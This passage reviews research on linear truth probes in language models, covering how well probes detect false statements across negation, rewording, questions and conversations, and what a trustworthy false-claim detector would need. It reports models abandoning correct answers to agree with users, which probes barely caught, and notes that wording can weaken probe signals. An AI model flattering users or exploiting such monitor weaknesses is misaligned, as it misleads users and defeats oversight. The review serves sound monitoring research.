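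Gemma 3 4B chose the correct label from four options for 55.3% of these 85 statements. It mislabelled half of the direct contradictions as paradoxes and labelled only 7 of the 17 sensible statements as coherent. With the labels reduced to coherent and not coherent, and the two groups weighted equally, its accuracy was 67%.

A probe on the activations just before the answer reached 79% on the same measure. Lee tested the probe only on cases it had not been trained on in any wording. Classifiers that used only the length or the words of a statement scored between 49% and 54%, so the probe was probably not relying on simple features of the text.

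The probe's higher score suggests that the model registered some inconsistencies it didn't report correctly. However, the probe had learned from labelled examples, while the model had only a short instruction. Every coherent statement was written as a control for a problematic one, so the probe may have picked up some other difference between the two groups. Lee didn't change the activations to see whether the model's answers changed.

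The 85 statements don't include ordinary falsehoods such as "Paris is in Spain", so they can't be used to test whether models represent impossible claims differently from ordinary false ones. If models do, a probe trained on factual errors could miss a claim that is wrong because of what a word means.

But a false definition may be similar enough to a factual error for one probe to detect both. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The impeller claim falls somewhere between a false definition and a contradiction like a square circle, since it is false by definition but doesn't sound contradictory.

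### Truth probes on negated and reworded statements

The statements in those five sets were short and plain. Negation is a harder test because it reverses the truth of a sentence while changing very little of it. Bao and colleagues trained probes on positive statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, which is a lenient threshold. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the 70-billion-parameter chat version.

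Probe results also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B with statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. But in layers 4 to 10 they misclassified almost every negated statement, and their accuracy recovered only in the middle layers. Perhaps the early layers represent the association between Paris and France but not yet the effect of "not".

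A probe may fail in a new format because the model no longer represents whether a statement is true, or because it represents this along a different direction in its activations. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, distinguished these explanations by training a new probe for each format. The new probes classified negated statements as well as the originals, so the activations still encoded whether the negated statements were true.

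Other changes had a larger effect. Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. Across ten models, true and false statements generally became harder to separate as the text became less like ordinary writing, even with new probes. The decline was about as steep for questions the model answered correctly. With one type of probe, the 70-billion-parameter Llama was the least robust model and Gemma 3 4B the most robust, so larger models aren't necessarily more robust.

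These changes were artificial, and the machine translations may have contained errors, so a natural rewording might do much less harm. But "Impeller dry, oiled it, restarted" is also unlike the sentences in a truth data set, so Haller and colleagues' results give little reason to assume that a probe would work on it.

### Truth probes on questions, documents and conversation

Bao and colleagues had more success when they changed the task. Probes trained on plain statements did better than chance on exam questions, trivia, questions about a passage and summaries of news articles. They also used a probe to filter Llama 3.1 8B's answers to trivia questions. Overall, 55.3% of the answers were right, compared with 64.1% of those the probe accepted. These figures imply that the probe accepted about 93% of the right answers and 65% of the wrong ones, so it improved accuracy but missed most errors.

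The success with passages could be a problem, because those tests counted an answer as true if it agreed with the passage. A probe that detects agreement with the passage might classify the impeller claim as true because it appears in the service manual, whereas a detector of false documents should classify it as false.

Asking a model whether a statement is true also changes the internal signal. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the direction that best separated true from false became almost perpendicular to the one for the statements alone, and probes trained without the question did much worse in some layers. But the question also helped probes trained on arithmetic work on facts. It may make the model evaluate different kinds of statements more similarly, which would fit the evidence that models find errors better when asked to.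 A developer could ask a second copy of the model about each line of a log, but reading its answers might then be simpler than probing it.

Probes did worse on claims that take several steps to check. One task was to judge whether exactly two of five listed cities were in Germany. A probe trained on a two-city version had an AUROC of only 0.57 on this task, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the task itself.

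Probes performed worst in the setting closest to a conversation. Ying and colleagues asked a model science and maths questions, first without context and then with a short biography of the user, who claimed relevant expertise and gave a preferred answer. When the model abandoned its original answer to agree with the user, probes trained on ordinary truths detected this little better than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

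The user may really have persuaded the model, in which case there was no falsehood to detect. But a probe trained on such cases could identify new ones almost perfectly, so something in the model's internal state distinguishes them. That signal might represent falsehood in an unfamiliar direction, or only a conflict between the user's answer and the model's usual one.

The later stages of training seem to make the problem worse. Probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on these cases in the 70-billion-parameter Llama before chat training, and 0.62 after it.

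Ying and colleagues also trained one probe on all their data, and it worked well in every setting, so a shared signal exists. But pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations along a general truth direction made the model slightly worse at preferring right answers to wrong ones, while directions for particular kinds of truth mostly made it slightly better. So the signal that is useful to a detector in the most settings may not be one the model uses to answer.

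### What a trustworthy detector would require

A convincing test would start with definitions that the model can reliably recall and plant violations of them in service logs, requests and long conversations. It would include reversed statements, since a model may store the two directions of a fact separately. The probe's training data would have to exclude the tested definitions and at least some of the formats. None of these studies did all of this. Most read the activations at the end of one short statement, but a log contains many claims, and the probe would need to find the false one.

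A test of the model's internal signals, like a test of its answers, would need some surprising but true statements. Slocum and colleagues' probe responded partly to hypothetical or unusual text, so a detector could easily flag true but unexpected news as false. To show that the model had noticed the error in a way that affects its objections, researchers would then have to alter the signal and see whether those objections changed, using random alterations for comparison.

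Even a fairly accurate probe could raise too many false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 log lines are false, and the probe catches 90% of the false lines but also flags 5% of the true ones. It would catch 9 errors and flag about 500 true lines, so fewer than one alarm in 50 would be right. This problem is hard to foresee from a high AUROC on a test set that is half true and half false.

Detecting deception is even harder, because a truth probe can at best compare a claim with what the model has learned. It can't distinguish a lie from an honest mistake, or assess a claim when the model never learned the relevant fact. Someone trying to deceive the model can also choose wording that might weaken the probe's signal. Typos and odd word order weakened it in Haller and colleagues' tests, even though nobody was trying to hide anything.
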